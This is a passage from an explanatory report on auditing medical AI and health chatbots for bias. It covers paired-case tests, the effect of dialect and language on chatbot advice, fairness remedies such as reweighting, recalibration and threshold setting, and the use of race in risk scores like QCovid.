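The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour did not help to predict cancer in this collection. A model could still work badly on dark skin if it was trained on few examples. Another attribute can also stand in for race. In a set of American medical records, G-AUDIT rated clinical specialty a likelier shortcut than race or sex for two of three tasks. But about 95% of the paediatric patients in those records were Black, so a model that recognised the specialty could still treat Black patients differently. G-AUDIT also cannot test an attribute that nobody recorded, so it would not have helped with the unlabelled mpox photographs.

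### Errors that cancel out

An audit by race or sex can miss groups of patients who are alike in other ways and for whom the model performs poorly. Modenesi and colleagues look for these groups with a local calibration audit, which divides patients into "pockets" according to the features that predict their outcome. They use one part of the data to train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome. Two patients count as similar if many of the trees sort them into the same final branch, and clusters of similar patients form the pockets. They don't use race, sex or the audited model's errors to form the pockets. They then use separate data to measure the average error in each pocket and compare groups within it.

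The team applied this audit to the care-management algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness. They used 48,784 synthetic patient records that the original researchers had generated from the real ones, and converted the algorithm's score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The prediction was accurate on average, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed, but it was off in all five main pockets. In the pocket with the sickest patients, about a third of the records, the score predicted 0.78 conditions too few. In the four healthier pockets it predicted between 0.19 and 0.72 too many, so the errors cancelled out in the average. A second way of drawing pockets isolated the 3% of records with the most earlier illness, for which the score predicted 4.3 conditions and the data contained 7.7.

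The score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients, partly because Black patients were more often in the sickest pocket (49% of their records, against 33% for White patients), where the score was too low for both groups. Within that pocket, the underestimate was also 0.61 conditions larger for Black patients. Correcting the score for very sick patients of any race would reduce the part of the gap that comes from Black patients being in this pocket more often, but it would leave the gap between Black and White patients with similar records. When the team trained a model to predict illness instead of cost, no pocket had a detectable error or racial gap, although a small overall gap of 0.13 conditions remained.

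These results come from synthetic data and a use of the score that differs from how hospitals applied it. The method also needs an outcome that measures illness fairly. If the researchers had checked the score against cost, they would have missed the bias, as the usual checks did.

The same audit found errors that cancelled out in two classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays. Neither had a detectable overall error, but both underestimated the risk by 23 to 28 percentage points in a pocket containing 3% of the images. Small numbers limit this method even more than an ordinary subgroup audit, because it divides each group again. Of the women's X-rays, 53% fell in pockets with too few images to compare the sexes. In a separate audit of a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, the team had data on 23,216 hospital stays but could not compare Hispanic and White patients,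 because a few hospitals had treated most of the Hispanic patients.

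## Testing health chatbots with cases that differ only in who is asking

Subgroup audits are difficult for chatbots built on large language models because these chatbots reply in free text rather than with a score, and can give different advice when asked the same question twice. The advice also depends on how the user writes, so two people with the same illness may get different answers because one of them spells badly or plays down a symptom. Auditors therefore usually write the cases themselves and change one detail at a time.

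Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a June survey in which 34% of American adults used chatbots for health, including 25% who wanted to know what was causing their symptoms and 15% who were deciding whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly in May, up from 17% two years earlier.

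### How a paired-case test works

Suppose the health ministry adds a chatbot to its symptom app and wants to know whether it gives people from a minority less urgent advice. A tester would:

1. write a vignette, a short description of a patient, such as a 45-year-old with three days of fever who is now short of breath;
2. make a second version that changes only the stated ethnicity, the name, the language, the dialect or the spelling;
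3. send each version several times, in a new conversation each time;
4. score the urgency of each answer on a fixed scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, without knowing which version produced it;
5. compare the two versions of each case.

If two versions of a case differ only in who is asking, the illness cannot explain a difference in the advice. Khan and Paasche-Orlow tested symptom checkers this way, but with only four cases. Testers can also borrow cases from EquityMedQA, a group of question sets that Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues published for this kind of work in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024).

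Suppose the tester has 500 different cases and takes the most common score from each version's runs. The advice is less urgent for the minority version in 40 cases, more urgent in 20 and the same in 440. If the change of identity had no systematic effect, the 60 changed pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

(40 − 20)² ÷ (40 + 20) = 6.7

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in about one test in 100 (a p-value of about 0.01). On net, 20 more patients get less urgent advice, or 4% of the cases.

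Many studies report only the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the advice changed. The flip rate is the same for both of these invented chatbots, but only one of them treats the minority worse:

| Out of 500 pairs | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Less urgent for the minority version | 40 | 30 |
| More urgent for the minority version | 20 | 30 |
| Flip rate | 12% | 12% |
| McNemar statistic | 6.7 | 0 |

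Some paired cases get different answers only because the model's answers vary at random. Testers can measure this variation by sending the same message several times and comparing the answers. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, 2026) ran 16 invented cases ten times each and found that the model's decision differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The figure was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs.

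However, a flip rate no higher than this floor does not show that a chatbot is fair. Suppose a chatbot recommends urgent care in 20% of runs for one version of a case and in 10% for the version with a minority patient. Two runs of the same version disagree 25% of the time on average, and two runs of different versions disagree 26% of the time. The minority patient is half as likely to get an urgent referral, but the flip rate is only one percentage point higher. Bellibatlu shows that a real difference between versions adds only its square to the flip rate (here 0.1², or 0.01), and therefore recommends a test that takes direction into account, such as McNemar's.

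Repeating runs also cannot replace writing more cases. Fifty cases run ten times each give 500 pairs, but the ten pairs from one case share its wording and illness, so they provide much less evidence than ten separate cases. Young and Matthews (2026) note in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that when each case counts once, a test with six cases cannot give a p-value below 0.031, even if all six show a difference in the same direction.

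### Tests that state who the patient is

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary from the researchers' institution, the models more often recommended advanced scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Extra care can harm patients, because invasive procedures carry risks and a needless psychiatric assessment can delay treatment for the actual illness.

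Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases. GPT-5's decisions varied with the patient's label at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o.

Two tests from 2026 found no clear effect of race. One used 60 cases under 16 sets of conditions to examine ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched that January. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the service gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. However, a test with 60 cases could easily miss a modest gap.

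Playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice by 11.7. If 10% of answers would otherwise have shifted, about 57% would shift when symptoms were played down. A chatbot whose advice does not depend on a patient's stated race could therefore still fail a group whose members tend to understate their symptoms.

The other test, by Young and Matthews (November 2026), covered 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model assessed patients in pain who differed only in race and sex, which were either stated or implied by a name. None of the 1,386 differences between a White man and another patient was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Ratings of pain differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids are less certain, because the first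 part of the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The commercial models were also small and from 2025, so the results may not apply to the most capable current models.

The studies tested for partly different biases. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, whereas some of the clearest effects Omar and colleagues found involved income, housing and sexuality. Young and Matthews also cite an audit of emergency triage in which homelessness, substance use and a psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. A ministry that tested only for racial gaps could miss the groups at greatest risk.

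Results also depend heavily on the model. In Young and Matthews's study, the same White male patients got the high opioid dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in more than 9,000 emergency cases and found flip rates from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the flip rate in four of the five models. How much of this flipping is bias depends on each model's floor, the flip rate without any swap, which ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% in other work.

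Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added one line of background, such as a need for an interpreter, to cases based on 352 children's emergency visits. They told the models to ignore such details. Qwen2.5-7B still changed the urgency level in 16.0% of comparisons, and a version the team had trained further on triage changed it in 5.3%. Larger models and medical models were not consistently more stable. But these figures compare each case with a version without the extra line, so some of the changes may come from adding any line at all. Comparing "requires an interpreter" directly with "speaks English" would better isolate the effect of language.

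Most of this research uses American social categories. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often than insured ones and rated women's need for pain medication lower than men's. Health ministries outside the United States need test cases that name the groups their own societies marginalise.

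### Tests that change how the patient writes

Many users never tell a chatbot their ethnicity or income, but their messages still show how they write. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues rewrote patients' messages in nine ways and sent them to GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med. They measured how much the responses changed, then subtracted the change that occurred when they reran the original messages.

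Typing errors changed the models' advice on whether to manage the illness at home in about 7 more cases per 100, and colourful, dramatic language changed it in about 13 more. Among cases that also had a doctor's answer, dramatic language led the models to wrongly reduce the recommended care on this question in about 6 more cases per 100, and typing errors in about 2 more. After the researchers added extra spaces to the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

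The typing errors and extra spaces were meant to imitate messages from people with limited English or little experience of technology. The imitation is crude, because someone writing in a second language also chooses different words and may leave out details. Llama-3-8B produced some of the rewrites and classified all the answers, so its mistakes could have affected the results.

In a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with ten doctors. GPT-4o gave the right advice on 91.7% of decisions about the original messages, slightly more than the doctors' 90.5%. Dramatic language cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

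Some rewrites may have changed the medical facts, so the team repeated the analysis on cases where most doctors gave the same advice for both versions. On average across four kinds of rewrite, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B, while the doctors' accuracy barely changed. The doctors' accuracy was stable partly because of how the team selected the cases, but the selection doesn't explain why accuracy fell so much more for some models than others.

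In the 2025 study, rewriting the messages tended to reduce the care that models recommended. In the 2026 study, however, models recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did, and rewriting the messages often made this worse. A ministry therefore can't assume that it knows whether its own chatbot will recommend too little care or too much.

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had an AI model retell 1,000 exam cases in full, rather than change only surface details. Each case was told in the voice of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who speaks in terms of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models, answered 63.5% of the clinical versions correctly, 54.6% of the financial ones and 53.1% of the cultural ones.

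In one case, a patient whose form of dementia does not usually cause hallucinations said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Most of the models took this as a sign of a different dementia known for hallucinations, although the patient was denying them. When the clinical version used the words "no hallucinations", most models got the diagnosis right.

The patients' accounts were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often contained extra details. Singh and colleagues found that neither length nor added medical content explained the gap, but they could not fully separate the effect of the voice from that of the settings used to generate each version. The accounts also came from a model, not from members of a real community. Telling the models to ignore the patient's manner of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. The gap halved when a model first rewrote the account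 as a clinical note and then answered from the note, though some rewrites contained invented details.

There is less evidence on how dialect affects health advice. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on general-knowledge questions they had answered correctly in standard English. On one set, accuracy was 7 to 20 percentage points lower when the same questions were in African American or Singaporean English. This selection exaggerates the loss, because some of the correct answers were lucky guesses that any rewording might change. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that at least nine of ten models associated African American English with negative traits when describing a neighbour or roommate, but it did not test medical advice.

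### Epidemic advice in minority languages

Models learn less about languages that have little digital text, known as low-resource languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compared models in 12 languages and found large gaps in medical performance, especially in low-resource languages. Further training on multilingual medical data improved scores by nearly 40% on average and more than tripled some scores in low-resource languages, which must therefore have been very low at first.

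Direct evidence on epidemic advice is scarce. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that languages such as Bangla and Vietnamese lack well-established datasets for testing health misinformation. It also cites evidence from Australian suburbs that COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy was most apparent in migrant and refugee communities, where chatbot errors about vaccines could be especially harmful.

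A ministry can build its own test. Fluent speakers should write questions about vaccines, isolation and symptoms as people in their community would ask them, because questions translated from English can miss local rumours and expressions. They should then mark the chatbot's answers against current official advice.

Suppose a chatbot answers 180 of 200 questions correctly in English and 150 in the minority language. If 36 questions are right only in English and 6 only in the other language, the McNemar statistic is 30² ÷ 42, or about 21, far too large to be due to chance. The average may hide a more specific problem:

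| Invented example | Questions | Correct in English | Correct in the minority language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 50 | 46 | 25 |
| Vaccines | 80 | 72 | 67 |
| Symptoms | 70 | 62 | 58 |

Most of the gap comes from advice about isolation, possibly because the isolation rules changed and the model learned from pages with the old ones. Giving the chatbot an up-to-date translation of the rules might fix this without retraining.

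To limit the damage from bad answers, a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India identifies high-risk messages and replies with text that experts have prepared. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (2026) reports that the chatbot recognised 86.7% of the emergencies in a test of 150 messages, so it missed about one in eight. Before relying on such a system, a ministry would need to know the percentage of emergencies it recognises in each language.

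### When different advice is right

A chatbot should sometimes give different answers depending on who is asking. Fever is more worrying in a pregnant woman than in most other young adults, and a 75-year-old with a respiratory virus may need treatment that a 25-year-old does not. Housing can matter too, because advice to isolate in a separate room is useless to a worker who shares a dormitory with 11 others.

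Aljohani and colleagues argue that race, language, insurance and housing should not change a patient's urgency level unless they affect the severity of the illness or how much of the patient's history is available. A tester can apply this by scoring urgency and practical advice separately. Before the test, doctors and members of the group concerned should decide which differences would be justified, just as they should decide how large a gap matters.

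### What happens with real users

A vignette contains all the relevant facts, but a worried person may leave some out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 British adults acted out scenarios such as a sudden severe headache. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever source they would normally use at home, then said what might be wrong and where they would seek help.

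| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot were as good as chatbot users at choosing a course of action and better at naming a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Some users also failed to act on correct suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

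Simulated patients used in place of the participants did not reproduce these failures. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

The trial took place in 2024, so newer models might ask better questions. Participants had to speak English, and the trial was not designed to compare ethnic groups. But it shows one way a paired-case test can miss bias. If people in one group volunteer fewer symptoms or trust the advice less, they can get worse care even when the chatbot gives the same answer to both vignettes in every pair. To detect this, a ministry would have to recruit people from each group, let them use the chatbot in their own language and record what they decide to do.

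### Chatbots and people with poor access to care

A chatbot with some bias may still help someone without a doctor. In a late 2025 survey, 14% of Americans who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days said they could not pay for a doctor's visit, and 27% said they did not want to pay for one, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). KFF's *Poll* (2026) found that young and low-income users were more likely than others to give cost or access as a major reason for using AI.

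In Pew's survey, 39% of Hispanic adults and 35% of Black adults used chatbots for health, compared with 29% of White adults, but use was lower among people with lower incomes (28%) than among those with upper incomes (48%). KFF's May poll found less variation by income, with about three in ten people at each level using AI for health at least monthly.

These surveys measure how much people use chatbots, not whether they benefit. In Pew's survey, 95% of users found the information at least somewhat helpful, but people who follow bad advice may not realise it was bad. For someone without a doctor, a chatbot should fairly be compared with a web search, a telephone line or no advice at all. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the chatbots did no better than people's usual sources. A free service available at night in a patient's own language could still be worth having, provided it reliably recognises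 emergencies and directs people to care they can afford.

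## Correcting the data, the model or the threshold

The remedy for a gap between groups depends on its cause. If the label records less of one group's illness, more data won't help, and the developer has to change the label. Retraining the model also won't make an inaccurate oximeter accurate. For other causes, developers can use the audit's results to decide where to start.

| What the audit shows for the group | Remedy to try first |
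|---|---|
| The model ranks its members poorly, and the training data include few of them | Collect more data |
| The model ranks them poorly, although the data include many of them | Reweight the examples, or train for the worst-served group |
| The ranking is good, but predicted risks are too low or too high | Recalibrate |
| Ranking and risks are both good, but too many infections fall below the threshold | Change the threshold |

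The last two remedies need no retraining, and they may be the right ones more often than developers assume. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant racial gap in AUC, so the models ranked patients about equally well in every group. But when all groups shared one threshold, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. The pattern was the same in another 299 models, some of them built on race-balanced data. All were simple classifiers trained on top of a separate image model that the team kept fixed. The team did not test whether new thresholds would close the gaps.

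### More data, or more weight for the data there is

A model needs examples from a group mainly when the group's illness looks different, as COVID-19 did in people over 80. Each added patient helps less as the data grow, because halving the random error takes about four times as many patients. New records also bring their own faults. For example, records from a clinic that rarely tests its patients will miss infections.

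When data from real patients are scarce, developers can generate artificial data. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, built a model that generates chest X-rays for a given disease, age, sex and race. They used it to make 565,154 images with a more even mix of groups, then trained a classifier first on these images and then on 66,000 real X-rays. Across five datasets, this raised the AUC by an average of 6.5% compared with training on real images alone, and narrowed the gap between groups in missed disease by 19.3%. Mixing real and artificial images in a single round of training raised the AUC by only 2.7%. However, the 97,903 artificial X-rays of Asian patients derive from a collection with only 2,452 real ones, so they can't show a sign of disease that was missing from the real images.

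Developers can also reweight training examples, as analysts do with phone data. A model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. If 9,500 of 10,000 examples come from group A and 500 from group B, the model can reduce its total loss most easily by improving its predictions for group A. A common correction gives every example the weight

weight = all examples ÷ (number of groups × examples in the person's group)

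which is 10 for group B and 0.53 for group A, so each group contributes half the total. But group B still has only 500 people, and any oddity among them now counts tenfold. For estimating an average, these weights make the 10,000 examples about as informative as 1,900 equally weighted ones. A large model may simply memorise the 500.

### Training for the worst-served group

Reweighting fixes the weights in advance. Worst-group training, often called GroupDRO, adjusts them as the model learns:

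1. calculate the average loss in each group;
2. multiply each group's weight by *e*^(η × loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment;
3. rescale the weights so that they add up to 1;
4. update the model using the weighted loss, and repeat.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.8. With η at 0.5, the weights become 0.43 and 0.57, and the second group's weight keeps growing as long as its loss is larger.

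This method fails when training can't remove the cause of a group's high loss. If many of a group's labels are wrong, the algorithm puts more and more weight on fitting the errors. The method also depends on how the developer defines the groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, a 2025 study, notes that categories such as "white" and "non-white" may miss the real cause of poor performance. If the model fails on images from an old scanner, grouping patients by scanner may work better than grouping them by race.

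Results have been mixed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that the rate at which ordinary chest X-ray models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Training with GroupDRO could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. But for models that label X-rays as healthy, narrowing gaps in error rates tended to widen gaps in calibration, an example of the conflict between fairness measures. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) found that worst-group training did not determine which patients with rare conditions remained below the threshold.

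### Recalibrating by group

Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its output. The usual formula works on odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

log(new odds) = *a* + *b* × log(old odds)

The developer estimates *a* and *b* for each group from people whose outcomes are known. In the first invented audit, the app predicted an average risk of 10% for group B, but 20% were infected. Raising 10% to 20% means multiplying the odds by 2.25 (from 1:9 to 1:4). If the same factor fits everyone in the group, a member's predicted risk of 5% rises to 10.6%, which is above the app's 10% threshold for a free test.

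If *b* is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of patients within a group, so it can't help if the model fails to separate sick members from healthy ones. It also needs reliable outcomes. If only half the group's infections are recorded, the developer will calibrate the model to half the true risk. The app also needs data on which group each user belongs to, which many users may not want to give.

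### Moving the threshold

Lowering a group's threshold finds more infections and causes more false alarms. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, 100 of them infected, and a lower threshold raises sensitivity from 70% to 85% and the false positive rate from 10% to 18%. The tool would find 15 more infections and cause 72 more false alarms.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people found | 70 | 85 |
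| Infected people missed | 30 | 15 |
| False alarms | 90 | 162 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 44% | 34% |

The change finds 15 more infected people but causes 72 more false alarms, or 4.8 for each extra infection found. That may be worthwhile if an alert means a free test. If it means ten days of isolation without pay, and members of the group earn £80 a day, the extra false alarms cost them £57,600 in wages, or £3,840 per extra infection found.

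The people who lose those wages are uninfected members of the group the change was meant to help. Much of the benefit goes to others, because isolation mainly protects an infected person's contacts, who may belong to any group. A ministry that lowers the threshold should therefore pay for the isolation or replace it with a quick test. If each wrongly flagged person misses one day's work for a test, the lost wages fall to £5,760.

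A simple rule for setting the threshold is to act when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

threshold = harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + benefit of finding an infection)

If the benefit of finding an infection is nine times the harm of a false alarm, the risk threshold is 10% (1 ÷ 10). The threshold is the same for every group when predicted risks are accurate in each group and the harms and benefits are equal. If unpaid isolation doubles the harm of a false alarm for one group, its threshold rises to 18% (2 ÷ 11), and the app finds fewer of that group's infections. Sick pay would remove the reason for the higher threshold.

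A lower threshold can also replace recalibration. For group B, a threshold of 4.7% on the uncorrected risk selects the same people as a threshold of 10% on the corrected risk. Recalibration is better if users or doctors see the risk estimate, because it makes the estimate accurate.

### When equality makes the tool worse

Suppose an app finds 90% of infections in group A and 70% in group B. A developer could equalise the two rates by discarding some of group A's correct alerts at random. This would help nobody in group B, and the app would miss 20 more of every 100 infections in group A. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down", which means making a better-served group worse off only to reduce a disparity. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that in medicine it may breach the duty to do no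 harm.

Training a model to minimise a gap between groups can have the same effect as deliberately discarding alerts. *Open Challenges* cites evidence that many popular fairness methods level down when applied to images and text. Results can differ for data in rows and columns, which most risk scores use. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods on such data and found that they tended to raise sensitivity in the disadvantaged group and lower it in the advantaged group. The drop in the advantaged group was large in 25% to 63% of tasks, depending on the method. That trade may be justified because the disadvantaged group benefits.

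There is no good estimate of how often levelling down happens in medical models, but fairness methods often fail to improve fairness much or make the model perform worse. In tests on synthetic and real clinical data, *FairSelect* (2026) found that only a minority of runs with a single method improved fairness. Many had no benefit or widened the gaps, and some narrowed them only with a large loss of AUC. *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* describes methods for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays that reduced both the gap among groups defined by two characteristics at once and the AUC. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) found that penalising unequal error rates barely affected the AUC and did not substantially improve fairness.

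Levelling down is visible when a developer reports each group's sensitivity and false positive rate before and after the correction, but not when the developer reports only the size of the gap.

### Newer methods that report no loss

Some recent training methods report smaller gaps at no cost in overall accuracy. Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, worked with models that match an image to a written diagnosis. For each training image, they calculated how much better it matched the correct diagnosis than the closest wrong one. They then penalised the model when these margins were distributed differently across groups:

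total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average difference between the groups' margins

The difference covers the whole distribution of margins, because two groups can have the same average margin while one has many more borderline cases. The researchers set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 0.5. The method needs patients' age, sex or race to train the model but not to use it.

On about 2,000 test images of skin lesions, the new method reduced the largest gap in sensitivity between six groups defined by age and sex to 26 percentage points, from 50 with ordinary training, and raised the AUC from 0.94 to 0.97. GroupDRO reduced the gap only to 46 points and lowered the AUC to 0.92. Plain reweighting did almost as well as the new method, with a gap of 28 points and the same AUC, so a developer should probably try it first.

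The gaps are based on very few patients, as only 13 women and 8 men aged 40 or under in the test images had cancer. The paper's counts of missed cancers, which may come from a single run, imply a smaller improvement, from about 28 points to 20. A second test, on glaucoma, shows that a model can be fairer than its predecessor and still be too inaccurate to use. The gap fell from 41 points to 31, but the model still missed 521 of 721 cases.

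Two other methods apply to models that write text. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports much smaller gaps between groups in chest X-ray reports, with overall quality comparable to the best existing model. An older approach, adversarial training, penalises a model if a second model can work out the patient's group from its internal data. In the same test, it scored about a quarter as high as *FairLLaVA* on a standard measure of report quality. Concentrating training on underserved groups also reduced bias without a loss of overall performance, according to *Evaluating and mitigating bias in AI-based medical text generation* by Chen, Wang and colleagues.

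### A new hospital or a new wave

Developers usually correct a model using data from one place. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital, then compared how they performed there and on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were accurate in Boston tended to be accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere.

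Moving a model to a new site can harm one group more than another. A model trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays wrongly called sick patients healthy at almost the same rate for women and men there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

A hospital might therefore do better not to choose the model with the smallest gap at the developer's site. Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal data contained the least information about a patient's group were fairer on average in new places, and that adversarial training gave the best results there, though it did poorly in *FairLLaVA*'s test. Zhang and colleagues' method kept some of its advantage on skin images from another collection, with a gap of 15 points compared with 23 for ordinary training. But the AUC of both models fell below 0.8, so their original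 results would not justify using either one there.

Even in the same hospital, a threshold agreed at the peak of one wave may be indefensible two months later or in a new wave if the infection rate has changed. Suppose the rate in the group of 1,000 falls from 10% to 2%, while the sensitivities and false positive rates at the two thresholds stay the same. The lower threshold now finds three more infected people than the higher one but raises 78 more false alarms, or 26 for each extra infection found instead of 4.8.

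QCovid, a British risk score, needed a correction within months. England's Chief Medical Officer commissioned it in 2020 to identify adults at high risk of catching COVID-19 and then dying or needing hospital care. In *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID)*, Clift, Coupland and colleagues (2020) built it from the records of 6.08 million patients and tested it on 2.17 million others. The 5% with the highest predicted risk accounted for 76% of deaths between January and April 2020. In May and June the score still ranked people well by risk, but it underestimated deaths among those at high risk. The team improved the fit by updating only the baseline risk.

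That repair works when everyone's risk has changed by a similar factor, but not when a vaccine or a new variant changes who is at risk. *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death or hospital admission in adults* (Hippisley-Cox, Khunti and colleagues, 2023) presents a new version for the Omicron wave, derived from data on 1.3 million people who had tested positive.

### Race or ethnicity as an input

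QCovid used ethnicity, in nine categories, to calculate a person's risk. The argument for including ethnicity is that it makes predictions better calibrated for each group. Suppose 9,000 people in group A have a 0.1% risk of death, 1,000 in group B have a 0.2% risk, and nothing else in their records distinguishes them. A model without ethnicity would predict a 0.11% risk for everyone, which is little more than half of group B's true risk. If officials give protection only to people whose predicted risk is above 0.15%, nobody in group B gets it.

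In 2020, Caribbean patients made up 1.1% of the people in QCovid's training data but 3.5% of the deaths, before any adjustment for age. In the test data, 13% of Caribbean patients were among the 5% of people at highest predicted risk, compared with 5% of White patients. According to *Common protocol for validation of the QCOVID algorithm across the four UK nations*, the score informed British guidance on shielding, under which the most vulnerable people stayed at home. Patients with higher scores could therefore be better protected but also more isolated.

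QCovid ranked patients about as well within most ethnic groups as overall. This does not show how much ethnicity contributed to the ranking, since much of the score's predictive power came from age. Ethnicity was also missing for 19% of patients in the training data, so the team had to estimate it.

The argument against using race as an input is that it can turn past inequality into a rule. For a long time, American laboratories estimated kidney function with formulas that raised the result for Black patients. One formula multiplied it by 1.159. American patients can generally start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimated function falls to 20. A Black patient whose unadjusted result was 18 would get 20.9, and her waiting time would not start until she was sicker. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that this calculation delayed Black patients' access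 to transplants for years.

Race-adjusted standards for lung function work similarly. If doctors accept a lower result as normal for Black workers, a Black worker must lose more lung capacity than a White colleague before doctors recognise the damage. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) calls for an end to race-based assessment of work-related lung damage.

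A growing number of American medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and leading pharmacy organisations urged the whole country to use race-free kidney formulas for decisions about medicines. But change takes time. New York City's evaluation of its coalition's work from 2021 to 2023 found that seven health systems had removed the race adjustment from one of three priority algorithms.

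Removing race from a formula can also cause errors. MDedge, a medical news service, reported that some kidney specialists feared the new formulas would make disease look more severe than it was. In 2020, Andrew Levey and colleagues proposed a more cautious approach that included telling patients how the formula used race and carefully using cystatin C, another blood marker of kidney function. Dropping race also affects comparisons between clinics. American officials stopped collecting some data on patients' race and ethnicity in July 2025. According to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026), leaving these data out of death-rate calculations could make thousands of dialysis centres look better or worse even if their care had not changed.

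Using race in the kidney formula made Black patients look healthier and delayed their treatment, whereas using it in QCovid could give people from harder-hit groups a higher score and so more protection. A developer should therefore check whether including race brings a group's predicted risk closer to the observed rate, and whether a higher score leads to more help or less. The first check needs an outcome measure that fully captures the group's illness, so medical cost is unsuitable.

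A better option still is to measure the factors that ethnicity stands in for, such as crowded housing, jobs that can't be done from home or local infection rates. The original QCovid included area deprivation but not occupation or the current infection rate. A later version for vaccinated adults, described in *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death and hospital admission in adults after covid-19 vaccination*, added the infection rate. It kept ethnic origin as an input because the risk of death was still higher among people of Indian and Pakistani origin.

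## Assigning duties, meeting the law and watching the tool in use

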